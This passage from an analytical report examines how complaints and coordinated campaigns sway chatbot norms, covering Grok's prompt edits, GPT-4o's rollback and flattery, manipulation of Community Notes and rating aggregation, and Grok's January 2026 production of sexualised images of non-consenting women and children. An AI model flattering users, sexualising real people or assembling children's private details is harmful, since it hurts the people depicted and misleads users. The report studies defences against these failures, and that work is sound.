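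An official's complaint can also affect people outside the official's country. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about the risks to children from Replika, a companionship app. Boles describes how the company then abruptly removed erotic roleplay, including for adult subscribers outside Italy. The share of negative posts in the app's Reddit forum rose from 13% to 38%. The regulator's concern was legitimate, but the company's response affected many users besides the children it was meant to protect.

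A complaint about a factual error can also give the person who made it influence over a model's norms. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta for defamation because its AI had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and agreed that he would advise the company on removing political bias from its AI tools. Starbuck was entitled to a correction, but a false statement about one man is not evidence that the model's political norms needed to change. It is unknown whether his advice has changed any of Meta's models.

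### How the cases compare

| Case | Who complained | Were they right about the fault? | First response | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok on political violence, 2025 | An X user, then Musk | No, multiple studies supported the original claim | Prompt edit within weeks | xAI changed the instructions again within days |
| Grok on threats to the West, 2025 | Musk | A matter of opinion | New answer by the next morning | Unknown |
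| Removal of GPT-4o, 2025 | Thousands of users | Yes about the lost choice; the one test found no loss of empathy | Reversal announced within three days | About six months |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Users, journalists and Musk | Yes about the historical errors | Function switched off within days | Six months, until Google replaced it |

How quickly a company acted depended much more on what it had to do than on whether the complaint was right. xAI could edit a prompt overnight, OpenAI still had GPT-4o's weights to redeploy, and Google could switch off a function, so none of them needed to understand the fault before acting. Google did need to understand it to repair the function, and that repair took half a year.

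The size of the protest didn't decide the outcome either. Wu counted more posts on the busiest days of February 2026 than in August 2025, yet OpenAI gave in in August and not in February. By February, it had newer models with warmer styles to offer, and it had given two weeks' notice instead of none. It also knew how few people still chose GPT-4o, which it couldn't have learned from the posts.

The campaign may have had its most lasting effect on people who took no part in it. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. Users can adjust how warm these models are, but anyone who keeps the default settings gets a personality that OpenAI developed partly in response to a small group's attachment to an older model.

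## Limiting the influence and speed of public reaction

Developers can limit the damage from public reaction by reducing how far any one group can move a norm and by controlling how quickly and strongly the model changes in response. A group's influence depends mostly on how developers combine people's ratings.

### Means, medians and caps

Suppose a developer asks users how cautious its chatbot should be with medical questions, from 0 (answer everything) to 10 (always send people to a doctor). The answers of 900 honest users are spread evenly from 5 to 7, so the mean and the median are both 6. Then 100 coordinated accounts all answer 0. The mean falls to 5.4, but the median, the middle answer when all are sorted, falls only to about 5.9. The median depends on how many answers lie on each side of it, not on how extreme they are, so the 100 accounts would have lowered it just as much by answering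 4.

A trimmed mean offers similar protection against small campaigns. The developer drops a fixed share of the answers at each end, here 10%, and averages the rest. The table shows the results as the campaign grows and the 900 honest users stay the same.

| Coordinated accounts | Share of all accounts | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 300 | 25% | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
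| 800 | 47% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0 |

Trimming stops working well once the campaign's share of accounts exceeds the share the developer drops. The median withstands a much larger campaign, but it fails once the campaign controls half of the accounts. With 1,000 coordinated accounts, the campaign determines the median.

The median is therefore only as reliable as the developer's check that each account belongs to a different person. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) put the cost of an account with a verified phone number at about $3 a month. At that price, someone could outvote the 900 honest users for about $2,700 a month. Stricter checks would raise the price but also exclude some honest people.

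The median has two other drawbacks. Most chatbots collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the median of those is just a majority vote, so a developer would have to ask users for a position on a scale. The median also responds as little to a vulnerable minority as to a campaign. If 100 of the 1,000 users were at risk of overdosing and needed the chatbot to be much more cautious, they would move the median by only about 0.1.

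A cap limits how much any one person's ratings can count, for example to one rating per subject per week. Caps matter because a few people usually do most of the rating. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 184 million ratings on X's fact-checking system and found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of them. The most active raters were also the most politically divided. When the researchers reran the system without the ten most active of its 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly displayed notes lost that status.

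Those ten people weren't necessarily manipulating anything, since a note that has only just qualified can stop qualifying if it loses a few honest ratings. The result shows why a cap on each person's influence might be useful, but also that it would restrict the most active raters, who do much of the rating. A cap also wouldn't limit a thousand people who each rate once.

### Making it pointless to lie

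A rule for combining ratings is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want, whatever everyone else reports. The mean is not strategyproof. Suppose three people want caution levels of 4, 5 and 9, so the mean is 6. If the person who wants 4 reports 0, the mean drops to about 4.7, which is closer to what she wants. She can't do the same with the median, which is 5, because any answer below 5 leaves it unchanged and any answer above 5 raises it.

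Taking the median of people's answers gives them no reason to lie when their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite point and likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction. Not all preferences about chatbots are like that. Someone might want either a full answer about overdoses or a flat refusal, and consider a vague answer the worst of all. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10 between those two extremes, he likes 0 best and 10 almost as much, and two other people answer 4 and 9. If he truthfully answers 0, the median is 4. If he lies and answers 10, the median is 9, which he prefers.

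Strategyproofness also depends on each person reporting only once. It doesn't stop someone with 1,000 accounts from manipulating the result, and it isn't meant to stop a large group from getting what it sincerely wants.

Preference tuning is harder to protect than a single scale because each answer has many qualities. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two possible answers. Suppose the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The total value to the two raters is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so a method that maximises the total chooses A.

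Now the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes brevity. A then appears to be worth nothing to him (0.5 − 0.5), so its total drops to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. His benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater gets nothing. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

Full protection against strategic rating can make the outcome much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible result, where k is the number of raters. A group of 100 raters could get a hundredth of the benefit they might have had. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same person's choice or always choose between the same two options.

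The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the developer can adjust each quality of the answers independently. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, takes the median for each quality, and chooses the model that does best under a pessimistic reading of the data. The method is approximately strategyproof because the limit on what anyone can gain by lying shrinks as raters supply more comparisons, halving when each rater supplies four times as many.

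But part of the guaranteed limit on lost quality grows with the number of raters. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep that part constant. Most users rate far too rarely for that, so the method suits a panel of paid raters better than a thumbs-up button. The results are also purely theoretical. They assume that each rater's preferences are a simple weighted sum of known qualities. The independence assumption is doubtful for a chatbot, since a shorter answer usually has less room for warnings.

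### Counting agreement between opponents

Bridging gives more weight to agreement among people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is X's Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X first decided which notes to show by majority, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), and later switched to a bridging formula.

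A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software predicts each rating as follows:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is how lenient this rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's viewpoint. The last term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. The software finds the values that best fit the whole history of ratings. The viewpoints it finds usually correspond to political orientation, even though the software has no data on who is on the left or right.

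X shows a note to the public if its helpfulness score, i_n, is above 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the note's political score, f_n, must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes strongly partisan notes. When fitting these scores, the software also penalises a large i_n five times as heavily as a large f_n, so it attributes support to helpfulness only when shared politics can't explain it.

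Take invented raters of average leniency, with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5, and let μ be 0.2. With the published penalties, and with the raters' own values held fixed, the formula gives these scores:

| Ratings | Helpfulness score (i_n) | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides say "helpful" | 0.70 | Yes |
| Only one side rates the note, and all say "helpful" | 0.33 | No |
| One side says "helpful", the other "not helpful" | 0.26 | No |

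In the second case, the score stays below 0.40 no matter how many people on that side join in. A coordinated campaign from one political camp therefore can't win on numbers alone, although it could with a mean or a majority vote.

A developer could reward a chatbot's answers in the same way, by counting approval only when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. X already does something close to this with notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that uses a version of Grok trained on what raters had found helpful. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes on display. Human raters still decide whether each note appears, but a chatbot's answers reach users without such a vote.

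### How accurate the displayed notes are

Notes that opponents agree on are often accurate, but not always. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that 97% of a random sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), however, an AI-based check classified 14% of the health notes that raters had called helpful as incorrect. Two human experts reviewed 89 such notes and found misread sources, claims that the sources didn't support and conclusions that went beyond the evidence. Raters may agree that a note is helpful without having opened its links.

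Bridging is also slow and often produces no result. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. During two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims it sampled got a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear. AI writers have since increased the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on the system at X's parent company, report 86% more displayed notes a day than before the first AI writer joined in September 2025.

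Notes still cover few posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check. A note was displayed on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged inaccurate and 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Notes were more common on the posts judged inaccurate, as expected, but Grok makes mistakes too, and some notes on accurate posts added context without disputing the main claim.

The notes that do get through are often about subjects that don't divide people politically. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found that notes about scams bridge easily because both sides recognise fraud, while the vocabulary of partisan notes included the names of politicians and news outlets. This seriously limits bridging as a way to set a chatbot's norms, because X can show no note when raters disagree, but a chatbot asked about abortion has to say something. If bridging finds no agreement, the old answer stays,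 and the developer has in effect sided with whoever preferred it.

### How campaigns can fake or block agreement

Bridging rewards agreement between opposing viewpoints, so an attacker can try to create accounts that appear to hold such viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues simulated this in two steps. First, each fake account rates old notes as a person with a particular viewpoint would. The attacker can predict those ratings because X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its data. In the simulation, 100 accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up with viewpoint scores from −0.4 to 0.4. Second, all the accounts rate the target note "helpful", and the formula counts this as agreement between opposing viewpoints.

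Fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold, or up to 7.0% if the accounts adding them kept to the range of viewpoints reached in the simulation. Notes with very low scores were safe from this. Ten accounts for a month, plus the time needed to vote, would cost about $30.50.

The researchers also found that a "not helpful" vote can sometimes raise a note's score. With the raters' values fixed, the software in effect draws a straight line through the ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis, and uses the line's height at the middle as the note's score. If all the existing support comes from people at −0.5, a single "not helpful" vote from someone at −1 tilts the line and raises its height at the middle.

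These figures apply only to the core formula. X also looks for groups of accounts that vote together, requires "helpful" ratings from both sides, and rechecks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes, so they know these safeguards well but also have a stake in how the safeguards are perceived.

Blocking a note is easier than promoting one, since either side can withhold its agreement. Truong and colleagues ran the formula on simulated ratings and found that 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down any note they thought helpful, no helpful notes got through. These raters had shifted the consensus so far that the software could no longer identify them as unreliable. Bridging is therefore weaker against this kind of sabotage than against one-sided enthusiasm,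 whereas the median in the earlier example held until the campaign reached half of the accounts. However, the raters and notes were artificial, and the formula missed over 40% of helpful notes even when everyone was honest.

People have organized campaigns to influence public ratings. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a conspiracy-minded account called Shadow of Ezra, which asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to mark down a note correcting its claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had been on display but was gone after about 24 hours. CJR found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other.

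It is hard to know how much the appeal mattered, because notes often disappear without one. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) that 30.2% of displayed notes later stopped being displayed. Once a note became public, ratings surged, and people whose views differed from the writer's increasingly rated it unhelpful. Some of this may be organised, but a displayed note also attracts sincere opponents who hadn't seen it before.

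Even a rejected note can do damage if people treat it as a verdict. In October 2025 someone proposed a note wrongly stating that MSNBC's footage of a protest in Boston was from 2017. X's filter kept the note from being displayed publicly, but according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it.

### Why slow feedback and strong reactions don't mix

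Limiting influence doesn't help if a developer overreacts to feedback that is honest but out of date. A simple model shows why. Let x be the distance between a norm's current setting and the right one, with positive numbers meaning too cautious and negative numbers too permissive. At each step the developer makes a correction, but the complaints it is reading are about the previous version:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g · x(t−1)

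The number g is the strength of the response. If both starting values are 1, the distance changes like this:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| g = 1.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.16 | 0.52 | 1.91 | 1.29 | −1.01 | −2.55 |

When g is 0.2, the model settles smoothly. When g is 1.2, the first correction leaves the model only slightly too permissive. But the developer is still reading complaints about the overcautious version, so it loosens the norm again, which leaves the model further from the right setting than it was at the start. New complaints then push the norm too far back the other way, and each swing is wider than the last.

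This depends on the delay. If the developer could respond to the current version, the same strong response would take the distance from 1 to −0.2 and then to 0.04. With the delay, the model overshoots whenever g is above 0.25, and the swings keep growing whenever g is above 1.

This only illustrates overcorrection. Nobody has measured g for a real developer, and a real developer would probably notice the swings and stop. xAI's edits to Grok in July 2025 look a little similar. They moved its answers to the right, then sharply to the left after the Hitler posts, and back to the right within days. But we can't conclude from that sequence that delayed feedback was the cause.

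Based on the model, a developer could take the precautions of making smaller corrections and using fresher information. For instance, it could record which version each complaint is about and discount complaints about versions it has already replaced. Jackson and colleagues give a related reason for Cursor's five-hour cycle, which is that it keeps most of the feedback tied to the version they are training. They expect that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Fast updates can be safer than slow ones in this respect, although five hours leaves little time to find out where a surge of complaints came from.

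### Asking users who didn't volunteer

Surveying a random sample of users avoids the bias that comes from counting only those who choose to comment. In the earlier example, 5% of a million users disliked a change, but 84% of the comments were hostile. If the developer asked 1,000 random users and all of them replied, about 50 would say they disliked it, and the estimate would usually be within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. Random sampling keeps commenter bias out of decisions based on ratings, and it gives a better measure of public opinion to employees who might otherwise rely on their replies on X.

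Sampling also makes campaigns more expensive, because the organisers can't choose who is asked. If a campaign controls 1,000 of a million accounts, a random sample of 1,000 will include one of them on average. Selvam and colleagues calculate that letting only a random 1% of users vote on each note would multiply the cost of an attack by 100, to about $3,000 in their example. X has adopted a milder version in which everyone can still rate a note, but X also calculates a score from only the ratings it requested and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much.

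Low response rates weaken this protection. Suppose the developer invites 20,000 of its million users and 5% of ordinary users reply. A campaign with 5,000 accounts, or 0.5% of users, would receive about 100 invitations. If it answered them all, it would supply 9% of the responses. The developer can reduce this problem by paying people to take part and by requesting more ratings on subjects that get few, where a campaign can most easily sway the result.

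A sample is also likely to miss rare harms. If a change endangers one user in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 users will probably include none of those endangered, so sampling can't replace a channel for complaints.

### Testing a change before everyone gets it

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, waits, and then widens access in steps. This limits the harm from bad training data and hurried decisions, but it doesn't help with retrieval, because a hostile post can reach every version at once. It also delays the new version for most users, which matters most when that version fixes something dangerous. Even a small stage can include many people. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, 1% was five million people.

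A staged release also catches only the faults that the developer is looking for, which is how the April 2025 update to GPT-4o got through its small trial. OpenAI afterwards proposed an additional "alpha" phase for people who opt in to give direct feedback. Volunteers' comments may explain faults better than thumbs-down ratings do, but campaigners can volunteer too. If 1,000 of them joined 4,000 other testers, they would make up a fifth of the group.

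Blocking tests are fixed checks that a version must pass before release, whatever its ratings. They protect the model against drift from conversations and ratings, and against an employee's edit that affects other subjects. They can also cover retrieval if the developer gives the model hostile search results and checks whether its answers turn hostile. For the father's complaint about paracetamol, the tests might include questions from a frightened parent, a nurse and someone who seems suicidal. An edit telling the model to answer all overdose questions directly would probably pass the first two tests and fail the third.

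Someone has to write and maintain these tests. A test can also preserve a bad norm, since a model that rightly answers a harmless question will fail a test that expects it to refuse. A campaign can succeed by changing behavior that no test covers, such as how sympathetically the model describes one side in a small country's election.

### Keeping a record and a way back

A change log records what the developer changed, when, why and on what evidence. It is most useful against hurried human decisions, because an employee who has to record the evidence may stop to check the facts if all they have is a screenshot that three million people saw. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little detail. It promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

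Logging a change doesn't prevent it, and a developer can easily record "user feedback" as the reason no matter who the users were. Logs also don't capture drift from ratings unless the developer records how the model's answers changed as well as the text of its instructions. Publishing too much detail can help attackers. Because X's data was open, the predictor for the simulated attack on Community Notes could be trained for no more than $20, but researchers could also find the weakness and help fix it.

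Expiry dates can keep emergency edits from outlasting the emergency. If the employee who added the line about overdoses at 11 p.m. had to set it to expire after 72 hours, it would disappear unless someone reviewed and renewed it. This mainly protects the system prompt, but the same rule could apply to an emergency block on a search source. Reviews take staff time, and a good fix could lapse because nobody renewed it, so the developer needs a warning before the deadline. Campaigners who know the deadline can also time some of their pressure to coincide with the review.

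A rollback can undo changes from any route except retrieval, because the posts remain online. The developer has to keep the old weights ready to run, and it loses any safety fixes in the new version. The problem may come back if the developer later trains on the same ratings or conversations. Campaigners can also demand a rollback, since a group that dislikes an improvement may find it easier to force the return of the old version than to design a new one. Users who wanted GPT-4o back forced its return for about six months.

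### Norms that feedback can't change

Some norms shouldn't depend on public approval. A developer might decide that its model must never learn to encourage suicide, invent evidence against a named person or hide the fact that it is an AI, however much positive feedback it gets for doing so. These norms have to be kept separate from the ordinary reward, because if they were only one term in a weighted total, enough approval could outweigh almost any violation.

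In the café example, a minimum quality score of 0.75 would have ruled out the flattering reply, which scored 0.7, however much users liked it. A developer can apply a similar minimum in training, in blocking tests and in a check on answers before users see them. The check on answers also offers some protection when the model has been reading hostile posts.

Ranking instructions by authority isn't enough to protect a model's core norms. OpenAI's root rules take precedence over any message, but that ranking applies to what the model reads while answering. If later training rewards answers that break a root rule, the model may follow that rule less reliably even though its wording hasn't changed.

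The main drawback is that a mistake in the core is hard to correct. Even a rule with a serious purpose can be wrong in a particular case, as Facebook's rule was for the Vietnam photograph. The core should therefore be small and specific, and a named group should be able to change it through a slow procedure that requires evidence. "Don't give overdose figures to someone who appears suicidal" is a better candidate for the core than "be careful with medical questions", which could justify refusing the father any useful help.

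Campaigners can still argue that a particular case falls outside the rule, or pressure the people who are allowed to rewrite it. None of these controls would stop an owner who can override them and agrees with the campaign.

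## When a fast response is right, and how the public can be heard

Most of the controls described so far make a developer slower to respond or harder to persuade. When the public is right, people continue to be harmed while the developer checks accounts, waits for a sample or runs its tests. Users often notice a fault before the company takes it seriously, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. Excluding the public wouldn't make a model neutral, since it would then follow the norms of the few employees who wrote its rules.

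Those employees can be badly wrong. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines for its chatbots. News Sniffer's *Meta faces backlash over AI policy that lets bots have ‘sensual’ conversations* reports that the guidelines allowed "sensual" conversations with children and let the bots help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected that the company had revised the guidelines only after Reuters made them public. Until then, people outside Meta couldn't complain about the guidelines because they hadn't seen them.

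### The Grok images of January 2026

The strongest recent case for a fast response involves Grok's image tool. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Users asked Grok's account on X to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

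Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images made by Grok in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of them, reviewed a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images, but it also counted those of men and children and covered a slightly longer period.

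The group's figure for children, about 23,000 images, is extrapolated from 101 in a random sample of 20,000, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth. These counts don't measure how many of the people pictured had agreed to the edit. Some users were probably altering photographs of themselves, but other people pictured clearly hadn't agreed, such as the woman who wrote on 5 January, "I didn’t give you my permission".

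xAI didn't need a new norm in order to act. Grok's acceptable use policy already banned the sexualisation of children, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out on 2 January. X first responded officially the next day, after nearly a week of complaints. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X blamed users for their prompts and warned that it could suspend them, but announced no change to Grok. The restrictions then came in stages:

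| Date in January | What X did | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Threatened users with suspension | Anyone could still request the images |
| 8 (9 in some accounts) | Limited image creation on X to paying users | Subscribers could still request them |
| 14 | Stopped Grok's X account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | Users could still make sexual content privately in Grok's app and on its website |

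Five days passed between X's first statement and its first restriction. Conger and colleagues estimate that Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, which would come to about a million over those five days. This is only a rough guide to the effect of the delay, since daily totals varied and the paywall reduced the number of images without stopping them. Deleting an image doesn't remove the copies people have saved, so a late restriction does little for the women already pictured.

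X's usage figures would have been a terrible guide. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the platform's history, though he didn't mention the images. The people who requested the images were presumably satisfied. Many of the people shown in them had taken no part in the exchange, so they couldn't have used a rating button to object. Public complaints were one of the few ways they could reach the developer.

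### What the regulators added

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain what it had done to protect users (Ofcom, 2026). X introduced the paywall around that deadline. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Figueiredo, Santiago and Brandstätter (2026) report that Malaysia and Indonesia went further and blocked the tool. X introduced its wider restriction on 14 January, after California's attorney general opened an investigation, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

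This order of events suggests that legal pressure mattered, but victims and journalists were pressing X at the same time, so their influence can't be separated from the regulators'. Unlike them, the regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to have a site blocked in the UK.

Ofcom also worked at two speeds. It demanded answers within days, but it can't find that X broke the law until it has gathered evidence, issued a provisional decision and considered X's response. It was still publishing updates on the investigation in October 2026.

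The quick restrictions only partly worked. After 14 January, Grok mostly stopped responding to requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Nine reporters then tested it for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) and found that it sometimes made such images even when they told it the subject hadn't consented. An emergency restriction therefore needs testing as soon as it is live, by people trying to get round it.

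*The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Musk called attempts to stop the images an "excuse for censorship". Sky News' *Ofcom investigating X* (2026) quotes a critic of the government who made a more careful objection. He disliked the feature too, but feared that regulators would end up suppressing Grok as a whole, and free speech with it. That is a serious objection to blocking a chatbot, because a block also removes its harmless answers, but a much weaker objection to switching off one kind of edit to photographs of real people.

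### One mother's complaint to Meta

A complaint can deserve a quick response even if few people make it. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes how Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted a video of herself and one of her young daughters singing in a car. When she later viewed it on Facebook, Meta's chatbot was suggesting a question about it: "Who’s the child passenger?"

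Robins tapped the suggestion, and the chatbot named both of her daughters. It had apparently combined her page with years of posts by relatives, including the girls' grandparents. It then suggested asking how old they were, and answered using birthday posts and birth announcements.

Robins had only a few hundred followers, but her video about the experience went viral. Meta replied that it had "missed the mark" and had fixed the issue behind the questions, according to Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s approach to online privacy* (2026). The fix Marketplace describes concerns the suggested questions. It is less clear whether the chatbot would still assemble the same facts for a stranger who typed the question without a suggestion, which is the more dangerous case.

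The evidence was good even though it came from one person. Robins was directly affected, she had screenshots, and Meta could look for the same behaviour in its own product. But she had to go public to protect her family's privacy, and she now finds the attention uncomfortable. A private reporting channel would have suited her much better if the people reading the reports could switch off a feature.

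### Protest, boycott and false accounts

Most pressure on developers is more organised than this, but organisation is not in itself a sign of bad faith, as the campaign against the Grok images shows. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes open letters in which three US senators asked the heads of Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores. Newswav reports that 28 organisations also asked the two companies to drop Grok. The signatories coordinated by agreeing on a demand and making it together.

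The three senators also openly identified themselves. Apple and Google could check the claims, compare them with their own store rules and allow for all three being Democrats. The senators' party is a reason to read the argument carefully, but it doesn't affect whether Grok made the images.

A boycott can put pressure on a developer without adding evidence. After Reuters revealed Meta's chatbot guidelines, the singer Neil Young left Facebook, and his record company called Meta's use of chatbots with children "unconscionable". This revealed nothing new about the chatbots, but it made the existing evidence harder to ignore. Young was not one of the children at risk, but children can hardly organise a boycott, so a developer that listened only to the people directly harmed would miss many of them.

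Suppose one person runs 600 accounts posing as worried parents, all claiming that a chatbot gives strangers children's names. That is manipulation because the identities are false. The developer should treat the 600 complaints as one at most, and shouldn't report them as public demand. But it still has to test the claim, because if the chatbot does name children, they are in danger no matter who runs the accounts.

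In all three cases, the coordination affects how much a developer can learn from the number of complaints. The developer needs other ways to decide whether the complaint is right.

### Four tests for a complaint

Staff can often check whether a reported chatbot fault is real by asking the chatbot the same question many times. If a fault appears in 5% of answers, 20 attempts will miss it about 36% of the time, while 100 attempts will miss it less than 1% of the time. Faults that appear only after weeks of conversation are much harder to reproduce.

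Checking that complainants are real and affected matters most when a campaign claims to speak for many people, and less when staff can verify the fault themselves. Complaints can't be strictly required to come from the people affected, because those people may be children or may not know what the model has done to them.

How long a developer can investigate before acting depends on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can reverse it. The developer has time to survey users about an irritating tone, but must act immediately if a sexual image of a child is circulating.

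**Would the same complaint succeed if the other political side made it?** The complaint about Grok's images clearly would. Tech Policy Press' *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok Undressing Controversy* describes targets ranging from private citizens to the First Lady of the United States, and the wrong is the same for all of them. Musk's complaint about Grok's answer on right-wing violence probably would not, since a left-wing user who objected to an equally well-supported answer would have had little hope of being promised a fix.

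A developer could apply this last test by swapping the parties' names in a complaint before passing it to the employee who decides. The standard of evidence should stay the same, though the model's answers may differ. If good studies find more violence on one side, a fair model will report that.

The tests can also conflict. Suppose that several hundred accounts, most of them a week old, claim that a chatbot coaches teenagers to starve themselves during long private conversations. Staff try for a day to reproduce the behavior and can't. The developer should wait according to the first two tests but act according to the third, because the harm would be severe and possibly fatal.

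One way to weigh this is to compare expected costs. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, H the harm of leaving the function on for two more days if it is, and C the cost of switching it off for those two days. A pause is worthwhile if

p × H > C

If the claimed harm would be 50 times as bad as pausing a function, even a 3% chance that the claim is true justifies a pause. But at 3%, about 97 of every 100 such pauses would be unnecessary. Campaigners who understood this could switch off the function whenever they liked by inventing scares. Twenty scares a year, each leading to a two-day pause, would keep it off for 40 days.

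A higher threshold makes the developer harder to fool but slower to protect a real teenager, and no threshold avoids both problems. The developer can reduce them by narrowing the pause, which lowers C, and by looking for evidence that is hard to fake. For example, when a family complains, staff could ask permission to read the original conversation in the company's records instead of relying on a screenshot.

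### Stopping a harm before settling a norm

Many of these decisions become easier if the developer separates stopping a harmful behaviour from adopting a new norm. Staff can stop a specific behaviour quickly and allow it again if the complaint proves false. The developer should have better evidence before adopting a new norm, because it will also apply to cases nobody has complained about.

On 2 January, X could have stopped Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing without deciding on a permanent rule. A permanent rule is harder to settle because an adult may want to edit a holiday photograph of herself, and a cartoonist may want to draw a president in swimming trunks. Countries also disagree about which images to allow, and X blocked Grok from generating some of them only in places where they are illegal. Victims, artists and lawyers could have debated the permanent rule for months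 while the ban stayed in place.

Lasting rules took months. In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. A company could have waited for those measures before writing its permanent policy, but a woman whose picture was circulating in January needed action sooner.

Sometimes no temporary stop is safe. Refusing to answer the father's question about paracetamol may leave a frightened parent without help, but answering it may help someone take an overdose. When either option could seriously hurt someone, the developer has little reason to treat switching between them as a safe emergency measure.

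Critics can fairly object that temporary restrictions tend to stay. Google, for example, replaced its pause on Gemini's images of people with a new set of limits. The incentives favour keeping a restriction, because an employee who lifts one will be blamed if the harm returns and will get little credit if it doesn't. The people who have lost a harmless use may also never know that they lost it.

Expiry dates partly answer the objection, but a restriction imposed because of a severe harm shouldn't lapse automatically if the fault is still there. At the deadline, someone other than the person who imposed the restriction should have to renew it or lift it, and publish the reason. Some restrictions should become permanent. The objection is strongest when a government blocks a whole service, because the developer can't set the deadline and users lose far more than the harmful function.

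### Asking a thousand people

While a stop is in force, a developer has time to ask people who didn't volunteer an opinion. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the best-known attempt, *Collective Constitutional AI*, in 2023. They asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI system should follow. Using Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and can add their own, the participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

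Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike. To find statements that all the groups supported, the organisers used a score that is roughly the product of the shares of each group that agreed. With two groups, a statement that 90% of each supports scores 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9). A statement supported by 95% of one group and 30% of the other scores about 0.29, even if the first group is so large that most participants agree. Like the bridging formula for Community Notes, this prevents a statement from scoring high just because a majority supports it.

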